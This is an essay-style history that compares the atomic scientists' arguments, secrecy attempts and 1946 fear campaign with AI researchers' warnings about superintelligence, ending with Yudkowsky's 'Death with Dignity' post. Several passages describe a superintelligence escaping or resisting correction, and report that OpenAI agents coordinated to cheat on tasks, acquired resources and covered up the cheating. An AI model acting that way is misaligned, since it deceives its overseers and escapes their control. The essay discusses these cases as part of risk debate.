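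### If we do not, others will

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a uranium bomb was practical. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* warned that the bomb's radioactivity would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. The two physicists had no information that anyone else had thought of such a bomb, and considered it quite possible that nobody in Germany had. But the theory was in print, so Germany might be working on it. They believed that no shelter would help and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so they wanted Britain to start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

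Frisch and Peierls argued that it would be too late to start work on a bomb once Germany was known to have one. This is a better argument than the slogan "if we do not, others will", because it doesn't claim that Germany would build one. They also suggested ways to check whether Germany was trying, such as looking for German purchases of uranium and finding out where the inventor of the best separation method was working.

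Some of their estimates made the danger look closer than it was. They thought about a pound of the rare, light form of uranium would be enough to explode, but a bare sphere needs more than a hundred pounds. They also thought a separation plant could be small enough to escape attention, but the Americans had to build a new town in Tennessee for theirs. Martin and Halina write that the German project was "nowhere near creating a working weapon" when the war ended.

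The argument also gave little guidance on when to stop. Byers quotes Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation with the undersecretary of war, in which they agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Shortly before he died, Richard Feynman admitted ruefully that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left.

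Daalder writes in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the people who understand AI best are the most frightened of it, but build it anyway because they fear someone else will build it first. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) compares this reasoning with the 1940 memorandum. He distinguishes the fear that someone else will build it first from the belief that the discovery is inevitable, which he thinks makes it pointless to ask whether one should build it. One of his examples is James Chadwick, who realised in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to make the bomb, started taking sleeping pills, and was still taking them 28 years later. Tallarita concludes that, for some of the same reasons, people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is feasible.

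AI companies have better evidence about their rivals than Frisch and Peierls had about Germany, since OpenAI and Google sell the powerful models they train. But they have a weaker case for thinking that their own version would protect anyone. A British bomb could deter a German one because each government would control its own. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building a second one is no defence against the first. The argument for building one because rivals might is therefore much stronger for people who think their company could control it than for those who share Hubinger's fear.

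A frightened researcher can still say that his company is more careful than its rivals, but even a careful company can make a catastrophe more likely by joining the race. Suppose that a superintelligence built by his company would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, and one built by its only rival 20% of the time. If his company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if his company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses the argument needs some idea of the real ones.

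Winning might not leave much time for caution either. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, drew this lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so a team that left its safety work until last would have hardly any time to do it.

### Szilard tries to stop publication

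The theory was in print in 1940 because an attempt to keep it secret had failed in 1939. Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and secrecy contrary to the spirit of science.

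When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if they might die of it. People who hear Hubinger's figure today could have the same argument.

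In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and were holding back their papers.

On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a proper plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, which left the French as the main group that had not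 agreed.

Joliot refused, and his reasons were understandable. He believed in open science, and his group expected somebody to break the pact, which as far as they knew had come only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany. After learning of an American news release about similar work in Washington, they thought the plan had come too late. Szilard explained by cable that the Washington work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot still published.

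According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed at that point. Columbia published too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and official research began. The French publication thus helped start the German programme that Frisch and Peierls feared a year later.

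Weart says the plan came "within an inch of success", and one laboratory's refusal was enough to stop it. But Szilard shares the blame, because he promised a cable and didn't send it for two months. Weart also thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them.

Censorship did work in 1940. Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this wrongly, gave up on carbon and tried heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he had stopped the sensitive ones. By then France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the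 idea.

The secrecy itself alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. In a study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace judged that Szilard's efforts to keep results secret had limited or ambiguous success. While he was trying to keep results from Germany, Szilard was also urging the American government to speed up its own research, so he was never trying to stop the bomb. If so few people could not agree to delay publication, they would presumably have found it even harder to agree not to build a bomb.

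### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose each builder independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that three builders all hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and it falls quickly as the number of builders grows.

| Number of builders | All hold back, if each does so with probability 0.9 | All hold back, if each does so with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
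| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |

If each builder is 90% reliable and they fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is about 73% with three builders and about 59% with five, the number of companies at the frontier. Thirty builders would each have to be about 99% reliable to be as safe as the three.

Real builders' decisions depend on one another, though. Joliot published partly because he expected others to, and once he had, Fermi saw no point in waiting. Without an agreement, this makes restraint more fragile, because one builder's decision to go ahead gives everyone else a reason to follow.

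A binding agreement can make the dependence useful. Each builder promises to hold back as long as the others do, inspectors check, and anyone who cheats loses more than they gain. Suppose such an agreement has an 80% chance of holding, and all 30 builders obey while it does. If it fails, they go back to deciding separately. The chance that all of them hold back is then about 81%, compared with 4% without the agreement, and nearly the same for 50 builders. If 2 of the 30 stay outside the agreement, the chance drops to about 66%. More builders also make an agreement harder to reach, and when it collapses, all the builders are released from their promises at once.

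An agreement is easier to enforce if everybody needs something that a few people control. Breit didn't have to trust every physicist in America, because nearly all their papers went through a few editors. Chips might make an AI agreement enforceable in the same way. AI Frontiers objects that nuclear inspection works because bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, and that AI has no equivalent. That is a strong objection to a permanent system, but an agreement among the companies that need the most chips might still help for some years.

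### Harm from using it and harm from building it

In this arithmetic, a single failure of restraint is a disaster, but that wasn't true of building the bomb. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, and no state has used one in war since Nagasaki. A stored bomb causes harm only if somebody decides to use it or there is an accident.

Some harm was accidental, as when Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, far exceeded its expected force. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. But the harm was limited, and the government could learn from the mistake.

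On the loss-of-control view, building a superintelligence may be enough to cause a catastrophe, because developers have to run a model to train and test it. If it is much cleverer than they are and wants something they didn't intend, it might escape or prevent them from correcting it before anyone decides to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it could harm people without hating them. In an interview summarised in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he compares humanity to ants on a building site. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible and that people could solve it by trial and error, as they did flight, except that the first failure might leave nobody to try again.

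The simplest objection is that no one is about to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI can't. If he is right, the danger is not near, but that doesn't show what would happen if somebody built it later.

Another objection accepts that a superintelligence could exist but questions its motive for killing everyone. *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, a reply to an article from Yudkowsky's institute, points out that people build fences instead of killing every large animal. A superintelligence could likewise contain humans without eliminating them. This is a fair reply to the claim that it would have to kill everyone in self-defence, but a weaker one to the ant comparison, because builders don't regard ants as a threat. Humans who were permanently contained would also still have lost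 control of their future.

The evidence from current systems can be read both ways. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, stress that OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, but sees little sign that they acted of their own volition. Its greater concern is governments and criminals who use AI as a tool. Still, the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and software can do damage that nobody ordered without having a will of its own.

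Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, also thinks that people arguing about rogue systems overlook the main danger, which is the power superintelligence would give whoever has it, including an easier way to make other dangerous technologies. He thinks the harm comes largely from use, as with the bomb, but that many more people might be able to use superintelligence. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open model. People who fear loss of control therefore have to worry first about the five or so companies that might build a superintelligence, but those who fear misuse also have to worry about everyone who can download a model as capable as those companies' models were a few months ago.

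## What did the atomic scientists' public fear achieve?

After August 1945 the atomic scientists argued that only an international agreement could control the bomb, and they tried to frighten the American public into demanding one. Within a year they had helped change an important law. They never got the agreement, and one of the movement's leading figures later concluded that the fear had done harm.

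### A campaign to frighten people

For two months after Hiroshima the scientists said little in public, because the War Department had asked them to keep quiet. They began to speak out after the May-Johnson bill of 3 October 1945, which many of them read as a plan for military control of their subject. Scientists had formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and by the end of the month scientists from all the main sites had gone to Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its office that November were 35 or older (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). Oppenheimer and Fermi, who already advised the government, stayed out, and Oppenheimer supported the bill that the others had come to defeat.

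Garisto gives the movement's slogan as "No secret; no defense; world control!" The first two claims were reasons for the third. If the United States could have kept the secret or shot down every bomber, it would have had much less reason to share control.

Most of the campaign's effort went into making people afraid of an atomic attack. In January 1946 Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on separating uranium, told Collier's readers that he was writing to frighten them. "I'm a frightened man, myself," he added. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) collects many more examples. William Higinbotham of the Federation wrote that in any future crisis people would know that they, their house or their business might disappear in the next second. A Chicago radio station described an atomic attack on the city so severe that nobody tried to bury the dead and troops closed Chicago. In 1947 Reader's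 Digest imagined a radioactive mist over New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing, including looters shot by the National Guard.

*One World or None*, the movement's bestselling book, worked the same way. The physicist Philip Morrison had inspected Hiroshima after the bombing, and in his essay he described what he had seen there as if it had happened in Manhattan, where his imaginary bomb killed about 300,000 people.

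The campaigners used fear deliberately. One Manhattan Project veteran said in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally the public. The office manager of the Chicago association advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and incidentally give them some science. This was less cynical than it sounds, because most of the scientists felt the fear themselves and believed they were offering the only way out.

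### What people were supposed to do about it

In February 1946 Higinbotham asked the War Advertising Council, which produced public service campaigns, to help explain why the world needed to control atomic energy. Its radio messages began in late summer and reached the audiences of Bob Hope and *Amos 'n' Andy*. In one message, the council warned listeners that ignorance was a keg of dynamite they were sitting on. In another, it told them to read the newspapers and form discussion groups, because their vote might someday help decide whether atomic energy was used for war or peace.

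Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* argues that the campaign failed partly because it never told people how they could help bring about international control. The scientists assumed that anyone who understood the danger would demand the right policy, but they disagreed about what that policy was. Some wanted the United Nations to control atomic energy. Others, including Urey, wanted a world government strong enough to disarm its members. The scientists also couldn't afford the pamphlet that was meant to accompany the radio messages and explain the problem properly.

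That criticism is fair, but it isn't clear what a better message would have told people to do. Listeners could write to their congressmen, and many did. By the autumn of 1946, however, Congress had no bill before it to create international control, and an agreement also needed Stalin's consent.

The largest appeal for money came even later, in November 1946, when the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Einstein, asked for $1 million for public education. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) reports that the committee published leaflets, arranged lectures and supported some of the first documentary films about nuclear weapons. By the time of the appeal, the negotiations the committee hoped to influence were close to deadlock.

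### The victory in Congress

The scientists did much better against the May-Johnson bill. Each of the four main sites sent people to Washington, where they planned to meet senators three times a week. Truman had withdrawn his support for May-Johnson before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over from the army at the start of 1947.

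The scientists didn't do this alone. Some of Truman's officials disliked the May-Johnson bill, and senators were quarrelling over which committee should deal with atomic energy. But the scientists protested loudly at the right moment, so it is reasonable to give them a large share of the credit.

Boyer writes that the Act created only "the appearance of civilian control" and that the campaign otherwise achieved practically nothing. This is too harsh, because when the armed forces asked for custody of the atomic bombs in 1948, Truman refused and left them with the civilian commission. Boyer is right, though, that civilian control did little to restrain the arms race, since the commission made more bombs every year.

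Fear probably helped the scientists get a hearing, since senators wanted to meet the people who had made such a weapon. But they won the argument over who should run atomic energy in the United States and how much secrecy scientists could work under. Congress could settle those questions by itself, and the scientists could tell their supporters which bill to oppose.

### The Baruch Plan

The best chance of international control came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal presented in March 1946 and Oppenheimer did much to write. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous plants. No nation would be allowed such a plant of its own, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a national plant was secretly making bombs. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone else would have a clear warning.

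Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. On 14 June Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", so the government's spokesman was using the language of doom too. He had added a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

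Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and would discuss controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the risk first. The Americans also tested two bombs at Bikini that July, which probably made their offer look less sincere. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the main lines of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet agreement. The talks dragged on for another couple of years.

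Some Western critics thought the Soviet refusal was understandable. The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued that the plan would have let an international authority interfere in the Soviet economy, given the United States great influence over energy in poorer countries, and supplied a legal pretext for war. Hansen (1949) summarises these objections with approval in *Fear and the Bomb* and points out that the plan didn't commit Washington to revealing any of its atomic secrets.

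### What Americans believed

A large national survey from the summer of 1946 lets us check how much of the slogan people had accepted. Interviewers questioned people in June and August, before and after the Bikini tests. Eberhart (1947), who reported mainly on the longer interviews, found it remarkable that about 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb.

They largely accepted that there was no lasting secret. When interviewers asked how soon other countries could make a bomb, a quarter gave no answer, but only 2% said never and 5% said ten years or "a long time". Most of the rest thought it would be fairly soon.

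The public was much less convinced that there was no defence against the bomb. Only a quarter agreed with the scientists. More than a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries had the bomb, often because they had faith in American science, and the scientists' success with the bomb gave them reason to think it could produce a defence too.

The proposal for world control did worst, with people overwhelmingly opposed to giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Most took the proposal to mean handing a secret to foreigners. A third couldn't give even a vague answer, such as "to work for peace", when asked what the United Nations was for. Many who wanted to keep the secret had just told the interviewer that it wouldn't last.

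The interviewers also asked people how worried they thought the country was about the bomb, and then how worried they were themselves. Half said they weren't worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Yet only one in seven of the unworried thought there was no real threat. The others mostly said that they could do nothing about it, that they were busy, or that it was the government's job.

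Pollsters seldom repeated a question in these years, which makes it hard to follow changes. These are some of the more useful national results, mostly from Gallup:

| Date | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Whether they approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities | 85% approved, 10% disapproved |
| September 1945 | Whether the development of the bomb was a good or a bad thing | 69% good, 17% bad |
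| October 1945 | Whether the new UN Security Council should control the making of atomic bombs | 17% said yes |
| Summer 1946 | Whether they themselves were worried about the bomb | About 50% not at all, about 25% worried |
| October 1947 | Whether the development of the bomb was a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 38% bad |
| February 1949 | Whether the development of the bomb was a good or a bad thing | 59% good, 29% bad |
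| Summer 1949 | Whether the United States should promise not to use the bomb first | 20% yes, 70% no |

The share of Americans who thought the bomb a bad thing more than doubled between 1945 and 1947, when the scientists' campaign was busiest. The scientists may deserve some credit for that, but John Hersey's report on the survivors of Hiroshima and the first serious quarrels with Moscow came in the same years and may also have contributed. Even in 1947 most Americans were glad to have the bomb, and by the summer of 1949, before anyone knew of a Soviet one, seven in ten wanted to keep the option of using it first.

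### The movement runs down

The movement was never large. Historians usually put the Federation at about 3,000 members at its height in 1946, and there seem to be no reliable totals for the separate site associations. Boyer writes that by 1947 many of the active scientists were worn out from speaking and writing and had begun to drift away.

Suspicion of Communists made matters worse. In the summer of 1946, the committee that ran the movement's public education work dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. It denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding says FBI documents clearly show that the committee wanted to remove possible Communist influence. From 1947, politically active scientists had more trouble getting security clearances. The movement began to police its own language, telling members in memos to separate their political opinions from scientific facts. That advice was sensible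 in some ways, but the purpose of the campaign had been to argue for world control, which was a political opinion.

Financial and political troubles had largely ended the movement by 1950, and the Emergency Committee disbanded in 1951. The Federation and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists survived but had much less influence over the public.

### Boyer's case against frightening people

The American historian Paul Boyer argued in 1986 that the campaign was worse than useless. He had heard Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, describe the children who would die in a nuclear war. It reminded him of the sermons about hell he had grown up with, which brought sinners forward in tears but led to cynicism afterwards, and he suspected that nuclear terror might have the same effect.

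His argument begins with the fear that Americans felt spontaneously after Hiroshima. The scientists deliberately made it stronger and kept it going, because they thought mass fear would produce mass demand for the abolition of atomic weapons. They tied this hope to one remedy, international control. When the Soviet Union and the United States failed to agree on it, the fear remained. Most Americans then looked for safety in having more and bigger bombs than anybody else. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

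Civil defence, the other outlet for the fear, fits this account well. It offered poor protection against a nuclear war, but it gave people something to do. Families could stock shelters, and children could practise hiding under their desks. The radio messages of 1946 had given people little to do. Boyer calls a 1950 book, *How to Survive an Atomic Bomb*, "grotesquely upbeat". The last chapters of his earlier history, *By the Bomb's Early Light*, follow the story from civil defence to what he calls "embracing the bomb".

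Some people saw the danger at the time. Niels Bohr wanted the scientists to talk more about what cooperation could achieve. Harry Emerson Fosdick, a New York minister, said that nobody had ever been frightened into real brotherhood. Lilienthal, by then the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that the public had lived for two years on horror stories, though his job gave him reasons to prefer good news. The critic Lewis Mumford worried instead that if the scientists shouted any louder, people would stop listening and become apathetic rather than demand more bombs.

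### The same charge from the left

Joseph Hansen, an American Trotskyist, had made a similar charge in June 1949. The scientists hoped that a vivid enough picture of atomic war would push the ruling circles towards peace. Hansen argued that mass fear can serve either reactionary or progressive ends, depending on who uses it. He thought America's rulers had used it to justify rearmament, loyalty purges and attacks on civil liberties as protection against the atomic bomb, which only America had at the time.

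He also noticed that the scientists' claims could support the case for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, an effect Boyer doesn't discuss. If atomic bombs were as devastating as the scientists said, such an attack might end a war in days, and some people were recommending one. In 1946 the movement had been telling Americans that one bomb could destroy a city. The Emergency Committee seems to have seen the problem by April 1948, when it warned Americans not to imagine that victory would be "cheap and easy" and said that even with atomic bombs they would need a costly ground invasion.

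Hansen's remedy was to replace capitalism with a planned socialist economy, which was even less achievable than the Baruch Plan, and he dismissed Blackett's hope for a bargain between the two powers. His point about fear doesn't depend on that remedy. People who are frightened of a weapon may want to abolish it, to own it or to use it first, and a speaker who describes only the weapon has no control over which they choose.

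### Rabinowitch changes his mind

The most damaging criticism came from inside the movement. Eugene Rabinowitch was the main writer of the Franck Report, according to the Nuclear Museum, and in October 1945 he co-wrote an article in Life that said scientists had a moral duty to warn the public. He also helped found the Bulletin, and in its January 1951 issue he judged what the warnings had done.

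Boyer quotes Rabinowitch's conclusion that the scientists, while trying to frighten people into reason, had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". Rabinowitch thought they had left the public "half-educated", because Americans had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it.

Rabinowitch deserves to be taken seriously because he was criticising his own work. But he was writing in 1951, after Chinese troops had driven the Americans back in Korea and when some people were demanding atomic attacks. In September 1949, when the Soviet test became public, Urey had said that scientists "were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right", as Time reported. Rabinowitch could now see that what he had warned about was happening, and it would have been natural for him to blame himself for more of it than he had caused.

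### Would calmer scientists have done better?

It is very hard to believe that the scientists would have got international control by speaking differently. Stalin's government set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, before the Federation existed and months before Urey's article. A more generous American offer might have changed Stalin's mind, though there isn't much reason to think so, and a change in the tone of the scientists' speeches almost certainly wouldn't have.

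Boyer accepts that Soviet policy and American anti-Communism also hurt the movement, but his claim that the arms race was "rooted in" the terror the scientists had cultivated is much stronger than his evidence. Elsewhere he makes a claim that is easier to defend, that the campaign's main effect was "probably" to increase support for stockpiling.

Even this weaker claim has problems. Americans didn't need the campaign to make them want to keep the bomb, since only 17% favoured UN control in October 1945, when the campaign was just starting. The campaign failed to change their minds, which is different from pushing them the wrong way. It isn't clear that the campaign terrified them either, since half the people in Eberhart's survey said they weren't worried at all. In early 1950, Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that scientists who had recently feared the public was forgetting the atomic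 bomb now feared hysteria about the hydrogen bomb. People in danger of forgetting the atomic bomb can't have been living in constant terror of it.

The growth of the arsenal is also a poor measure of public feeling, because officials kept the number of bombs secret. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 300 in 1950. Voters may have made the increase politically safe, but they didn't know how large it was.

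Some evidence suggests that campaigns of this kind had little effect in either direction. From September 1947 to March 1948, organisers in Cincinnati flooded the city with leaflets, talks and radio messages about the United Nations, and the sociologists Shirley Star and Helen MacGill Hughes studied surveys from before and after. The share of people who couldn't say what the United Nations was for went from 30% to 28%. Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 polls in *The Politics of Failure* and found that most people form their opinions about nuclear weapons from events they hear about in the news. He found no evidence that the opinions of experts and policy-makers spread to the public. If he is right, the Berlin blockade and the Soviet bomb shaped opinion far more than Urey did.

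The scientists weren't the only people spreading fear. Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes "dueling anxieties": some Americans feared the bomb, others feared falling behind in it, and both sides tried to frighten the public. An American who wanted more bombs in 1950 might have been remembering *One World or None*, but he had probably heard a politician's warning about Russia more recently.

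Rabinowitch's "half-educated" fits the evidence better than "abject fear". Graham found that awareness and knowledge were about twice as high for nuclear weapons as for arms control, and Eberhart's interviews show the same gap. Many of her respondents argued that the bomb made peace easier to keep, because no one would dare to attack a country that had it. The scientists had told them how powerful the bomb was, and they drew an understandable conclusion from that, but it was the opposite of the one the scientists wanted.

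### Fallout and the test ban

Scientists frightened the public again in the 1950s, and that time the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty. The campaign grew out of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radiation", but that none had burns and all were well. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* contrasts this with a letter from someone at the scene who saw islanders arrive with burns.

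The new campaign had measurable evidence, which was hard to doubt even for parents who doubted a physicist's description of the next war. Hydrogen bomb tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It fell on grass, cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and some of the strontium ended up in their bones and teeth. At the end of 1958, volunteers in St. Louis began collecting thousands of baby teeth, and researchers found that the amount of strontium-90 in them had risen as testing increased.

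Scientists still disagreed about how much harm the strontium did. They could measure it, but they had to estimate how many cancers such small doses would cause, and the physicist Edward Teller thought the danger trivial. For any one child, it was certainly tiny compared with the danger of a nuclear war. But the campaigners could ask why children should take any risk at all for the sake of a test, without having to show that civilisation was about to end.

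They also asked for much less than the movement of 1945 had. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists that called for an agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, which would not have required countries to create a world authority or give up any bombs. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 required even less, because it banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them to continue underground.

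Boyer says that fear of fallout played "a crucial role" in producing the pressure for the treaty. Mian and colleagues, who are physicists campaigning against nuclear weapons, say more modestly that the scientists' effort "helped enable" it. Both may be right, but there were other causes. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev as well as the public, and Khrushchev was falling out with China. The United States and the Soviet Union had already learned how to test underground. They could also detect most tests in the air from a distance, so they could set aside the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a complete ban.

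The earlier history is inconclusive. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, four years before the Cuban crisis, partly because of concern about fallout. But the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever made, and the United States resumed too. Public fear was evidently not enough to stop either government when it badly wanted to test.

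Fear of fallout explains the treaty's form better than its timing. Moving the explosions underground gave people worried about contaminated milk almost everything they wanted, but it would have done little for people worried mainly about nuclear war. Americans also favoured a test ban far more than they had favoured UN control of the bomb. In one newspaper poll from the Khrushchev years, only about one voter in six opposed a ban outright, and most of those opponents expected the Russians to break it.

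Fear doesn't explain why the first campaign failed and the second succeeded. The second campaign's pictures of poisoned milk were frightening too, and by Boyer's own account fear helped to produce the treaty. But governments could grant the second campaign's demand without giving up their weapons, which supports the part of Boyer's argument about remedies more than the part about fear. Stalin was also dead by then, and the scientists had years to make their case instead of a few months, so two campaigns can't show which difference mattered most.

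The modest demand also had a drawback, because much of the public stopped worrying once the treaty was signed. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes a "collective sigh of relief" after more than ten years of serious nuclear fear. After the treaty, the United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests as it had before, all of them underground.

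## What does despair from AI researchers do to the people who hear it?

The atomic scientists who frightened Americans in 1946 still believed an international agreement could save them. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, told his readers he no longer expected anything to work.

### "Death with dignity"

Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the small Californian nonprofit he co-founded to work on alignment. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* repeats one of his examples, that it would look better on our tombstone if somebody had heroically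 warned the managers of the fatal project than if nobody had tried.

He measured dignity in units of humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, so each earns about one bit. Somebody who thinks humanity is almost certainly lost can therefore still tell good work from bad. The smaller improvement is also far from worthless. With 8.2 billion people alive, an extra 0.1% chance of survival is worth

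0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8.2 million expected lives.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky wanted a new goal. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing. They could make themselves believe that some plan will probably work, but a false belief tends to spoil their other judgements. Yudkowsky preferred to keep his pessimism and change the goal from surviving to improving the odds of survival.

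Yudkowsky's post appeared on April Fool's Day, which confused readers. Near the end, he asked himself whether it was all an April Fool's joke and answered that of course it was. A colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI hadn't given up, though a plurality of its research leaders, weighted by their influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low.

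Yudkowsky came very close to despair about the outcome, but he was asking people to keep working. Many readers missed this request or couldn't act on it. One wrote that the post had "literally brought me to tears", and another that any talk of dignity was "tantamount to giving up". But a third said it had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment himself, since the experts evidently weren't going to.

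*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is the most careful of the complaints. It accepts the grim odds for the sake of argument but calls the slogan depressing, and notes that a search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. It prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from card games. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely draws, or "outs", could still save her, and plays as if one of them will come. It also reports that a leading alignment researcher said Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation, though the author didn't know how large the effect was.

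Some reactions were more worrying. One reader suggested going back to plans that people had rejected as too risky, because "a cornered rat should always fight". Another could imagine a third world war being a great thing if the two sides bombed each other's chip factories. Yudkowsky had warned against this sort of thinking in the post, and he repeated the warning in the comments. These are only the people who chose to reply on one website, so we can't tell which reaction was most common. But their replies show that one despairing message can make some people give up, others work harder and a few consider doing something terrible.

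In August 2025 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told The Atlantic that he wasn't saving for retirement because, he said, "I just don't expect the world to be around." Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing in his letter that "the world is in peril" and that he hoped to study poetry. Sharma's letter is gloomy, but he didn't claim that nothing would help. A month after his own remark, which sounds like pure resignation, Soares published a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for an international ban on building superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already asked governments, in Time in 2023, to shut down the training of the largest models.

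### Who was supposed to act in September 2026?

By this standard, none of the best-known statements of September 2026 was despairing. Coxon came closest to outright hope, writing "I am optimistic about the potential for coordination" in a passage that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints in full. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely, though he didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race. Marks wrote that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", according to TheWrap. Thomas and Irving both treated the outcome as something people could still change.

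Coxon was more pessimistic in later interviews, but the short deadlines he described still gave people a reason to act quickly. IBTimes Australia reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that his former colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

In his reply, Hubinger gave a frightening estimate, said there was no plan yet and asked the reader for nothing. Krueger's apology was similar. Neither man said the situation was hopeless, but a reader who saw only those few lines might well have concluded that it was.

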